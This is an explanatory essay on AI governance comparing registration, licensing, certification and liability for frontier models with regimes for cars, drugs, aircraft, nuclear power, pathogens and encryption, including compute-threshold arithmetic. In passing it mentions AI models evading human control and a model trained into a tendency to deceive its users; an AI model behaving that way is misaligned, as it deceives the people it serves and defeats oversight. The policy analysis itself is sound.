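# Registration, licensing, certification and incentives for AI systems: what other high-risk sectors offer and where the comparison fails

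## What registration, licensing, certification and incentives each do

Registration, licensing, certification and incentives are the four main instruments governments use to oversee activities that are useful but can hurt people. Authorities license nuclear reactors and stockbrokers, certify aircraft, keep registers of chemicals, and require drivers to carry insurance. Whether these instruments suit artificial intelligence became a practical question in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, was then openly advocating licences for the most powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Loose vocabulary has hampered much of the debate since, with people using "licence", "certificate" and "registration" interchangeably, or using one word for several things. A car helps show the differences because its owner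 encounters all four instruments.

### Four instruments on one car

Registration, as with a car's number plate, is a duty to tell an authority that something exists and give certain set facts about it. The owner needs nobody's permission. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) gave the classic definition of registering people for an occupation, under which the state cannot deny the activity to anyone willing to be listed. The police can use the vehicle register to find out who owns a car, but not how well the owner drives or whether the brakes work. This helps when a witness to a collision notes the plate number. Company registers do the same job. A company must name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf, and McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Model Registries* that this makes it possible to sue the company.

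A driving licence is permission to drive, and driving without one is illegal. The burden of proof is on candidates, who must show competence in a test and are refused if there is doubt. This gives licensing its strength, but it also means that some people who would have driven safely are delayed or wrongly refused. The authority can later suspend the licence, so it keeps some control over how the holder drives long after the test.

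Friedman thought the harms of licensing outweighed its benefits even for doctors. He observed that the demand for licensing seldom comes from cheated customers and nearly always from the trade itself, whose members then decide who may enter. He quoted the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn's count, from the 1950s, that 75 per cent of American occupational licensing boards consisted entirely of licence holders. Friedman's explanation applies to AI developers as well as to barbers and plumbers, because producers in any trade care intensely about the rules of their own business, while each consumer cares only a little. A handful of large firms is, if anything, better placed to act on that interest than several thousand barbers.

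Certification is an examiner's finding that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. In the European Union, a technical service tests samples of a new car model against rules on brakes, emissions and crash protection. A national authority then approves the type, and that approval covers every car built to the same design. Periodic inspections later check individual cars for wear. The authority learns only whether the car meets the standard, not whether it has hazards that the standard leaves out.

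An examiner's finding restricts no one unless another rule attaches a consequence to it, and these consequences vary widely. The law forbids selling cars without type approval. For accountants, in Friedman's example, most states let anyone keep books for a fee and reserve only the title "certified public accountant" for those who have passed the examination. The Vermont Statutes, in the chapter *Review of Regulatory Laws* (2020), define certification as a voluntary process that confers a title, and the only unlawful act is to use the title without having earned it. Product regulators rarely use "certification" so narrowly. It is safer to treat the examiner's finding separately from its legal consequences.

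Accident liability and compulsory insurance are incentives, or incentive-based oversight. They change what safe or unsafe conduct costs without prescribing the conduct. Liability law makes a driver who injures a cyclist pay damages, but it does not set rules for when to brake. The victim must prove that the driver caused the injury and usually that the driver was at fault, though under strict liability causation is enough. Insurance ensures that there is money to pay the victim, and because insurers raise premiums after claims, a careless driver starts paying before the next crash. Drivers with neither insurance nor savings have little to fear from a judgment. Lawyers call them judgment-proof, and compulsory insurance exists largely because of them.

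| Instrument | On the road | What the authority learns | What it can stop | Who must prove what | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Number plate | Who owns which car | Driving an unregistered car | Owner states facts; nobody proves safety | Collects facts before harm, uses them mostly after |
| Licensing | Driving licence | Whether this person passed the test | Driving by anyone without a valid licence | Applicant proves competence | Before harm |
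| Certification | Type approval and inspection | Whether the car meets the listed standards | Nothing alone; sale or use where a law demands the certificate | Manufacturer or owner satisfies the examiner | Before harm |
| Incentives | Liability and compulsory insurance | Little until there is a crash | Driving without insurance | Victim proves cause, and usually fault | Payment after harm; premiums before |

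### Acting before harm and after it

The last column shows whether each tool acts before or after harm, a distinction that applies to all regulation. Before-harm (*ex ante*) regulation relies on prediction, as when an authority refuses a licence to someone it expects to drive dangerously. After-harm (*ex post*) regulation responds to harm with compensation, fines or withdrawal. These labels describe when the authority acts, but liability is meant to affect people much earlier, by making them careful to avoid having to pay.

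Registration helps both to prevent harm and to investigate it. Friedman's example was a register of shops that sell firearms, which may help the police keep guns away from people likely to misuse them and, after a shooting, find out who had access to guns.

Waiting for harm before acting is tolerable when the damage is small enough to repair, someone can trace it to its cause, and whoever caused it can pay. Acting in advance requires knowing how to recognize danger before it causes harm. Driving examiners know what to look for because they can draw on evidence from more than a century of crashes.

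It is doubtful that advanced AI meets either requirement. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, that dangerous abilities can arise in a model unexpectedly and escape detection, and that the resulting harm could be severe enough to threaten public safety. Harm that severe is a reason to act early, but an early test may miss abilities that arise unpredictably. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation has to cover development, release and the period afterwards, which is sensible but leaves open which instrument to use at each point.

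### What a frontier model is and how it reaches the public

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The Center for American Progress, a Washington policy institute, describes the term as a relative benchmark in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), so an unchanged model can drop out of the category when better ones appear. The center counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the leading developers, and notes that other American firms and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also working on such models.

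Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that *could* have abilities sufficient to cause severe harm. Their examples include helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon and evading human control. They use "could" because several of the safeguards they propose have to apply before anyone knows whether a given model has such an ability. The definition excludes narrow systems, even hazardous ones, such as a drug-discovery program that produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers set it to look for poisons. They would leave a tool like that to more targeted law. They also concede that their wording is too imprecise to put in a statute.

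To train a frontier model, the developer first collects a huge amount of text, computer code and often images, then runs a long computation on many specialised chips. This computation adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, typically to make it better at predicting the next word or part of a word. The number of arithmetic operations this takes is called the training compute, and lawmakers often use it to decide which models a rule covers. A second, smaller round of training teaches the model to follow instructions and decline certain requests. Testing for useful and dangerous abilities takes place alongside training.

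The developer's own staff can then use the model, for instance to write software or run experiments. This is internal deployment, and it may come months before public release or replace it. A limited preview may follow, as when OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners on 26 June 2026, before the general launch. In a broad release, the public uses the model through a chatbot, and other companies use it through an interface that lets their software send it requests. Some developers instead release an open-weight model, which means they publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run it.

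A model's abilities can change after release. Developers update it, customers retrain it for their own purposes or connect it to other software, and researchers find ways to improve its performance. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information emerges about a released model's abilities.

A car passes from design to sale at a fairly definite point, and regulators require type approval then. The timing is harder to choose for an AI model, which could be licensed before training, internal deployment or public release. A licence required only for public release does not cover internal deployment, while a licence for training requires a decision about a model that does not exist yet. Anderljung and colleagues considered licensing for deployment and, more tentatively, for development.

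The other difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no single purpose for which an examiner could test its safety. Drug regulators approve a medicine for a named condition, and a car is for carrying people and goods on roads. But the same AI model may summarise patients' notes in a hospital, help a pupil with algebra and draft a fraudster's emails, and its developer will have planned for only some of these uses.

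The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for American state governments, quotes four conditions under which Nebraska considers licensing the right way to regulate an occupation. The potential harm must be serious enough to justify restricting entry; practitioners must work without close supervision; the scope of the work must be clearly definable; and the work must not consist mainly of things that anyone may do. A frontier model arguably meets the first two conditions. It fails the third and does poorly on the fourth, since much of what people ask of it, such as a letter, an explanation or a recipe, needs no licence when a human does it. Nebraska wrote the conditions for people, so they don't settle anything about AI, but they suggest that an AI licence would have to specify particular abilities or uses rather than cover AI in general.

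### Mixed regimes and misleading names

Hardly any regime uses one instrument alone. In Germany, car owners must show proof of insurance and a valid inspection to get plates, so registration is also a way to enforce the insurance and inspection rules. REACH, the European Union's chemicals regulation, combines registration with licensing. Companies must register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year, and substances of high concern also need special authorisation. Most American states license building contractors, but Alaska and Washington, according to the Institute for Justice's *Alternatives to Licensing*, generally require only that contractors register and carry a bond and insurance. A customer with a complaint can claim against the bond or the insurance. The institute campaigns against occupational licensing, and its example shows that this lighter combination exists,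 but not that it protects customers as well as licensing does.

The names of these schemes are a poor guide to what they do. The National Governors Association classes the certificate held by "certified nurse aides" in American nursing homes as a licence, because aides may not work in a federally regulated home without it. The association also distinguishes registration from a registry, which is only a list and can include licensed professionals such as physicians. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States must "register" with the Federal Select Agent Program, which inspects them and runs background checks on key staff. This registration is a licence, because the government can refuse or revoke it.

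An instrument's effect can also change while its name stays the same. Friedman noticed that states kept reserving more tasks for certified public accountants, and each addition made a voluntary certificate more like a licence. An AI safety certificate could change in the same way if, for example, public agencies began to buy only certified models.

A practical way to tell a certificate, a registration and a licence apart is to ask what happens to someone who goes ahead without one. If the person loses only the use of a title, the document is a voluntary certificate. If the person faces a fine for not filing, and the authority would have had to accept the filing, it is a registration. If the authority can refuse and its refusal is binding, it is a licence.

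A requirement can be binding in practice without a statute, which is why Americans disagree about their government's review of frontier models. The executive order that created the review, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls it voluntary and disclaims any mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that no developer can safely decline after seeing the government force a competitor's models off the market. An article in Just Security, written the same month as the order, argued that the administration could not lawfully impose a permit system without backing from Congress. These positions are compatible, because a review that companies are afraid to skip works like a licence whether or not a court would uphold it.

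### Where things stand in December 2026

Governments are using or considering all of these approaches for AI, but unevenly. California, New York and Illinois have enacted disclosure laws for frontier developers (compared in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and China requires providers of public generative AI services to file with the authorities. The US federal review remains nominally voluntary, and the White House had still not published the framework for it in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, one of which would require approval before any advanced model's release.

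## Judging whether another sector is a good model for AI

People who draft AI rules nearly always borrow from an older regime, but they disagree about which one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested AI versions of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American power reactors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Others prefer the rules for drugs, aircraft or banking. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) mentions a group of Cambridge researchers who came up with 55 analogies for AI.

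It is more useful to ask whether AI shares the features that make a particular instrument work in its home sector than to ask whether AI is "like" a reactor or a pill. AI will resemble both in some respect, so a general likeness is little help in choosing among the many available models.

### Seven features that make an instrument work

Licensing depends on a well-defined product. A drug approval covers a named substance at a stated dose for a stated condition, and a pharmacist can tell which approval applies to a given packet. When a product's boundaries are vague, as those of a general-purpose AI model are from the start, firms argue about whether they need permission, and permission for one purpose ends up covering others that nobody examined.

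Approval regulation and certification also depend on examiners being able to measure harm before a product is in use. A drug trial counts illnesses and deaths among treated and untreated patients. AI testers mostly measure what a model can do and infer what harm might follow. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk. It adds that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range when a regulator wants a single threshold. Experts also disagree more about what to measure for AI than for a medicine or an airframe, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

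Setting a technical standard requires understanding what causes the harm. An aviation authority can specify the load a wing must bear because engineers know why wings break. Liability has a similar requirement, since the victim must prove the cause. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) argue in *When code isn't law* that nobody can directly analyse or audit deep-learning systems against regulations as they could earlier technologies, because the systems' behaviour emerges from training rather than design. This weakens the comparison with aircraft more than the comparison with drugs. Regulators have approved many medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understood, because a good trial can partly substitute for an explanation of how a drug works.

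A certificate is informative only while the product stays the same. Type approval works for cars because each car off the production line matches the one examiners crash-tested. If a product changes every few weeks, its certificate applies to a version that is no longer on sale.

Registration is easier to enforce when a product requires a scarce, traceable input. If every maker must first buy a rare material, an authority can trace that material to find makers who failed to register. Without such an input, the register contains mainly firms that were willing to register.

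The check before release matters more when a product can't be recalled. An aviation authority that approves a flawed aircraft can ground the fleet, but nobody can call back an escaped virus. A regulator facing that kind of risk has reason to demand more proof of safety in advance, even if it wrongly refuses more applications as a result.

Finally, detailed rules only make sense if the regulator knows roughly as much as the firm. Otherwise, the firm should have to analyse its own risks, write a plan and follow it, while the regulator checks that it does. This is called management-based regulation. Coglianese and Crum (2025) recommend it for AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* because they think fixed guardrails are unrealistic there.

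### Six sectors and AI compared

The ratings below are coarse, and a specialist in any row would want to qualify them.

| Sector | Well-defined product? | Harm measurable before use? | Cause understood? | Same after approval? | Inputs scarce and traceable? | Recall possible? | Regulator as well informed as firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Yes | Mostly; trials miss rare effects | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Nearly, once it has the trial data |
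| Aircraft | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, apart from approved changes | Parts traceable but not scarce | Yes, by grounding | Partly |
| Nuclear reactors | Yes | By calculation, since accidents are rare | Yes | Largely | Yes, nuclear fuel | Shutdown, yes; fallout, no | Largely |
| Dangerous pathogens | Yes, by list | Partly | Partly | No, they mutate | Samples, yes; genetic sequences, no | Not after escape | Partly |
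| Chemicals | Yes | Partly; tests miss slow harms | Partly | Yes | Some precursors | Stock, yes; pollution, often not | Often not |
| Brokerage | Yes, by activity | Poorly; exams test knowledge, not honesty | Yes | No, conduct varies | Money is traceable | Broker, yes; losses, not always | Partly |
| AI | No | Poorly | No | No | Chips, partly; data and code, no | Hosted model, yes; open-weight model, no | Rarely |

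Drugs, aircraft and reactors, the sectors people cite most often, have the most favourable rows in the table. Their regulators work with stable products and can pull them from service. AI is more like dangerous pathogens, which also change and can escape control. To keep up with the changes, American law requires officials to review the list of controlled pathogens and toxins at least every two years. Klyman and Piliero suggest assessing the risks of AI systems in secure facilities before release, similar to the assessments for research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

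Different sectors can serve as precedents for different parts of AI regulation. *Beyond Training* (2026) seeks a precedent only for monitoring how people use AI systems after release, and finds the closest one in anti-money-laundering rules. Banks monitor individual transactions, nearly all of them routine, and report the few that look suspicious. A company that hosts an AI model could do something similar with the requests it receives. The banking rules took thirty years to spread to more than 200 jurisdictions, and they don't help in deciding whether an AI model is safe to release.

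### How researchers have chosen their cases

Most researchers have picked sectors by intuition. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, tried to do better with a systematic search across US federal agencies, the first of its kind for advanced AI. Working for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they scored agencies on five measures:

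- restrictiveness, from the number of words such as "shall" and "must" in an agency's regulations
- expertise, from the share of staff with doctorates
- enforcement against powerful companies, from fines on members of the S&P 500 share index since 2000
- use of risk assessment, from the frequency of related terms in the regulations
- attention to uncertainty, measured in the same way

They dropped a sixth measure, attention to unlikely but very severe risks, because they could not get valid results. That is a pity, because designers of frontier AI rules need a precedent most for those risks.

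Sixteen regulators scored in the top 5 per cent overall. The Environmental Protection Agency came first, with nearly twice the score of the second-placed Federal Reserve. The list also included the nuclear, drug and aviation regulators, six financial regulators, the Coast Guard, the Federal Railroad Administration and the office that licenses commercial rocket launches. Anderson-Samways and colleagues knew of no earlier AI case studies on several of these, including the rocket office, which already has to judge unfamiliar machines from private companies before they fly.

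Counting words is a crude method, as the researchers admit. Rules on hemp farming and train horns were among the highest-scoring individual regulations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ranked last for attention to uncertainty, which seems inconsistent with its work on drug trials. Interviews with experts broadly supported the results, but there were only five. A bigger limitation is that the scores measure how an agency regulates, not whether people became safer. The shortlist is therefore a guide to what to study, and the researchers say it does not endorse any agency's approach.

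In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed existing work that draws on nuclear history to advise on AI. She searched academic databases and the web and found 43 pieces in four areas.

Some works study the early years of a transformative technology, such as the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret, or the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, on one reading because it would have locked in American dominance. A second group covers security strategy, including a proposal that rival states threaten each other's AI infrastructure to deter any of them from seizing a decisive lead. A third considers international institutions, above all an "IAEA for AI". The remaining works, on safety regulation within a country, are the most relevant to anyone writing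 a licence. Hatz describes them as relatively new and quite optimistic. One of the main ideas they borrow is affirmative safety, which requires a developer to show that certain risks stay below a limit set in advance.

Hatz mostly defends the nuclear comparison. She argues that critics assume its only purpose is to supply an institution to copy, when scholars also use it to find precise terms for strategic problems, learn what failed, and open ambitious proposals to discussion. The weaknesses she reports are in the evidence. We cannot observe how the Cold War would have gone without the IAEA, nuclear weapons are a single case, and the historical record is biased. Her defence is persuasive for historians and strategists but less so for legislators, because she accepts that transferring a policy directly requires a much closer similarity than these other uses do.

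### The nuclear comparison

Much of the disagreement over the nuclear analogy comes from treating two regimes as one. Under the domestic regime, a national regulator licenses each reactor for safety. Under the international regime, states try to stop the spread of weapons by controlling materials and inspecting facilities. An argument against using one regime as a model for AI may not apply to the other.

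The case for the comparison with nuclear regulation begins with severity, since an accident or attack could do more harm than the responsible party could pay for, which is a reason to require permission first. Critics answer that the danger from AI, unlike the nuclear danger, has not been proven. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, found that AI catastrophe scenarios were less detailed than nuclear ones, and doubted that the public would ever fear AI as it feared the bomb after Hiroshima. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that this oversimplifies the past. The future looked just as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order, several of them thought the spread of weapons was unstoppable, and the first international authority took more than a decade to build. Her point means that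 uncertainty doesn't justify waiting, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence about AI.

Supporters also point out that few organisations can build either technology. Klyman and Piliero reject the analogy overall but accept this point, because a leading model needs large numbers of advanced chips and, by their account, the United States and China hold more than two thirds of the world's supply. They object that the builders are companies. In 2023 companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two. This is a serious difficulty for a treaty between states but matters much less for a domestic licence, because private companies own many American power reactors and still need a licence.

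Nuclear safety engineering is an attractive model because operators must make the case for safety themselves, report incidents and face inspectors with real expertise. But a reactor's operator can calculate how the core will behave, and an AI developer has no comparable theory of its model. Judge and colleagues accept this difference but would still adapt the expert agency, which they think has succeeded in aviation and nuclear power. They seem right about the agency, but this leaves open how a developer could show that a risk is below the limit. Without a way to show that, affirmative safety, which requires developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe, would either amount to a ban or become a formality.

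Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, make the fullest case against the nuclear model. They first argue that AI has wide civilian use, being useful in almost every trade, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and its politics are tied to weapons. Klyman and Piliero add that a nuclear power station can run without the steps needed to make a bomb, while a single AI model can help one user find a medicine and another make a neurotoxin.

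Röhrlich disputes that the line between harmless and harmful uses of nuclear technology was ever that clear. She writes that most proliferation crises arose from disagreement about where the line lay, and that governments had to negotiate it. But the negotiators could argue over a physical quantity, the level to which a state enriches its uranium. No such number separates harmless from harmful uses of an AI model. This is therefore a strong objection to licensing AI in general, but a weaker one to licensing particular dangerous abilities.

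Horowitz and Kahn next argue that AI has no input that governments can reliably restrict. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Chips are the closest equivalent to enriched uranium, but smugglers have moved them into China in large numbers, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number needed.

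Sastry and colleagues (2024) give the best reply in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that chips are detectable, excludable and countable, and that their supply is unusually concentrated. Each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Controls could also leave ordinary computing alone, because high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips in 2022.

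Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect at a border. More seriously, anyone with moderate skill who downloads a trained model can skip the expensive training, whereas a thief who steals a bomb design still has to build the bomb. Developers can also get around the count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a developer who splits training among several cloud providers to a money launderer who splits deposits, and notes that a company with its own machines needs no provider at all.

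A perfect count of chips would tell a regulator only part of what it wants to know. IAEA inspectors compare declared amounts of material with what they find, backed by seals and cameras. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists what an equivalent AI body would have to confirm: the training compute, the type and size of the model, the completion of safety tests, and any limits on where and how people may use the model. Compute and size are quantities, like kilograms of uranium, but an accounting system cannot determine whether the tests were any good, because that is a matter of judgement.

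Control over nuclear inputs was never complete either. A reader who said they had worked on the non-proliferation agreements of the 1970s and 1980s commented under Horowitz and Kahn's article that control was lost long ago, since nine countries now have the bomb. But President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries would have it by the 1970s, and Vermeer counts only ten that have ever built one. Incomplete control may still slow the spread of a technology. Horowitz and Kahn accept that chip controls can gain time in this way. For now, chips can also help an authority identify who is about to train a very large model, which makes them a good basis for a register.

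Their last argument concerns strategic effect. A single crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves, like engines or electricity. They concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could change this by giving its creator a lasting lead, but in mid-2025 they considered the idea ambiguous and unproven. If they are right about the gradual effect, states have less reason to join a non-proliferation treaty. The argument does not rule out domestic licensing, since governments license plenty of things whose value grows gradually. But a gradual scale has no natural point at which to start requiring a licence, so the regulator must choose a threshold and keep moving it.

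The institutions Horowitz and Kahn prefer as models for AI include the FDA and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets global standards for air travel, so they aren't rejecting rules altogether. They make a strong case against an international cartel but say fairly little about whether a national regulator should examine an AI model before release.

### The trouble with studying only the survivors

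People who argue from other sectors usually list respected ones. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) supports independent oversight of AI by citing aviation, drugs and financial auditing. All three have long-established regimes, and the list omits similar regimes that failed and sectors that became safer without such a regime.

A sector can also become safer for reasons other than regulation, though people often credit the rules with the whole improvement. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) links regulation to a more than thousandfold gain in aviation safety, but says only that the rules "contributed". Jet engines, radar and better weather forecasts arrived over the same decades, and airlines had commercial reasons to make flying safer.

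The timing of safety laws also makes it harder to judge whether they worked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts that the United States made approval of new drugs mandatory after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, added requirements after the thalidomide tragedy, and tightened aviation standards after an air crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. When a law follows an exceptionally bad event, the next few years will probably be better whether or not the law works. But not every regime began after a disaster. Industry leaders championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which made some aviation certification compulsory, because they believed aircraft needed federal action on safety standards to reach their full commercial potential.

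Even the nuclear regime looks less successful on closer inspection. It has lasted for more than five decades, but countries without nuclear weapons have always contested their unequal status, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the IAEA cannot compel a state to comply. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that North Korea withdrew from the non-proliferation treaty in 2003, and that the exposure of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Vermeer adds that Atoms for Peace, the American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons, though it also produced much of the system for limiting them.

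Vermeer's report is unusual because it includes a clear failure, the American attempt to control encryption. According to *Restricting dangerous research*, the US government had a near-monopoly on the best civilian cryptography until the late 1970s, when academics published methods that anyone could use. The government kept its export controls, so American companies had to sell weakened products abroad. The controls did not stop the software from spreading, and constitutional protection for free speech made their legal basis doubtful. The weakened standards remained after the policy ended, and in 2023 researchers found related vulnerabilities in radio systems that public safety agencies use.

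An open-weight model is closer to encryption than to a nuclear reactor in its inputs and in how hard it is to recall. Both encryption and open-weight models are digital, have civilian and military uses, and cannot be retrieved once people have copies. Vermeer therefore warns policymakers against any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. He also considers the Internet, which developed largely under voluntary technical standards, although its designers were not initially addressing overt risks to human safety.

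Most comparisons leave out cases like these. Without them, nobody can tell whether licensing made a sector safe or whether rich, closely watched industries tend to acquire both licences and good safety records. A designer can reduce this bias by choosing cases for their features before looking at how they turned out. For a licence covering open-weight models, that would mean considering encryption before aircraft.

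## Deciding which companies, models and uses are covered

After choosing which sectors to learn from, a legislator has to decide who must obey the rules. Car rules apply to a type of product, medicine rules to a stated use, banking rules to a company, and nuclear reactor rules to a site.

For AI, the equivalents are the model, the use, the developer and the computing facility. Facilities are attractive to regulate because they are large, immobile and hard to hide. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required operators of computing clusters to identify their customers, and CSIS found no such duty in the state bills that followed. But unlike a power reactor, which has one purpose, a data centre may train a language model and render a film on the same day, and its operator can't necessarily tell which job is running.

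Rules on uses suit harms that depend on the setting, such as discrimination by a hiring tool, but they can cover a very wide range of activity. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) examine a Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. On their reading, a company that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed an assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Rules on uses also come too late for some dangers. If training gives a model a tendency to deceive people, its users, who may be the ones it deceives, are badly placed to notice.

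### Counting training compute

Legislators who want to cover models mostly rely on training compute. A developer can estimate this before training starts by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, and then by 6. The 6 counts the operations each parameter takes part in per token, about two when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter.

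For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, the sum is:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is above the European Union's main threshold of 10²⁵ and below California's threshold of 10²⁶. A successor with twice the parameters and twice the training text would need four times the compute, 1.44 × 10²⁶, and would exceed both. The table gives the thresholds as of mid-2026.

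| Law | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ operations | Basic duties |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European AI Office | Heaviest duties; the law presumes "systemic risk" |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Duties of a "frontier developer" |
| California SB 53 | The same, plus revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Further duties of a "large frontier developer" |

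JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53* explains that California's revenue figure only separates large developers from the rest. People often misread it as a condition for any coverage.

These figures are worth checking for amendments, because lawmakers have already changed similar ones. New York's law at first covered only models whose compute cost at least $100 million, with a separate provision for distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both with California's language, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado). Illinois uses the same threshold. The European Commission can change its thresholds without a new act of parliament, while California's law requires only a yearly reassessment. In September 2026, California's governor ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies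 to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed which companies to cover among the choices the state had to make in carrying out SB 53.

The 10²⁶ threshold never had much scientific basis. The Biden administration adopted it in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research that links it to catastrophic risk. Its supporters meant it as a rough way to cover the next generation of models. According to Maldonado, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above the threshold and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. But Epoch projects roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a rule written for a handful of models would soon cover many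 more.

### What the sum leaves out

A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. For example, a developer can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. If the small model has 20 billion parameters and is trained on 2 trillion tokens of that output, the same formula gives 2.4 × 10²³ operations. That is about a fortieth of the EU's upper threshold, although the small model may have inherited much of the large one's ability. New York's original provision on distilled models addressed this, but CSIS points out that it would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways.

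Training after the first long run also complicates compute thresholds. When legislators first proposed these thresholds, developers used about 99 per cent of training compute on that first run. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put the share of later training at 10 to 20 per cent and expected it to rise. California deals with part of this by counting fine-tuning and other modifications cumulatively. States would still have to decide whether to count compute from a run that crashed and restarted from an earlier point, from a technique that failed and added nothing, or from another model that wrote the training text, which may have used a great deal. These questions can be answered, but each state could answer them differently, and a developer close to the threshold would have reason to choose the most convenient answer.

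The formula also leaves out computation that a model uses after training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early example of a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering and usually does better with more time. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the 400-billion-parameter model above writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning for each answer, a billion answers take 8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice its training compute. None of this counts towards the threshold, and neither does the computation used when a developer runs hundreds of small models together on one task.

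An alternative is to cover models based on their capabilities. Maldonado wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Experts disagree over what to measure, and Ball and Ramakrishnan object that such a trigger would reward developers for not testing for these capabilities. For example, a company that never tests whether its model can help design a pathogen would not find out that the rules apply to it.

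The EU's combined approach seems the most workable so far. It uses compute as a first filter, but a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the AI Office can designate a smaller model that concerns it. Developers therefore have a reason to test their models, and not knowing what a model can do doesn't exempt them. This approach requires an office with enough expertise to notice the exceptions. An early version of California's SB 53 let the attorney general report on dangerous smaller developers, but covering them would have required new legislation. Lawmakers later dropped this weaker provision from the bill.

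### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to base coverage on the developer. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier.

They argue mainly by comparing banks with drugs. A failure in a bank's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, whereas a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of anything the manufacturer does next. This contrast is somewhat oversimplified, since drug regulators inspect factories as well as approving drugs. Still, an AI developer that hosts its own model is like the bank, because it keeps changing the model and has to defend it against new attacks.

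Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer may guard a valuable algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company that has a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge. The two could be very dangerous together even if neither is on its own.

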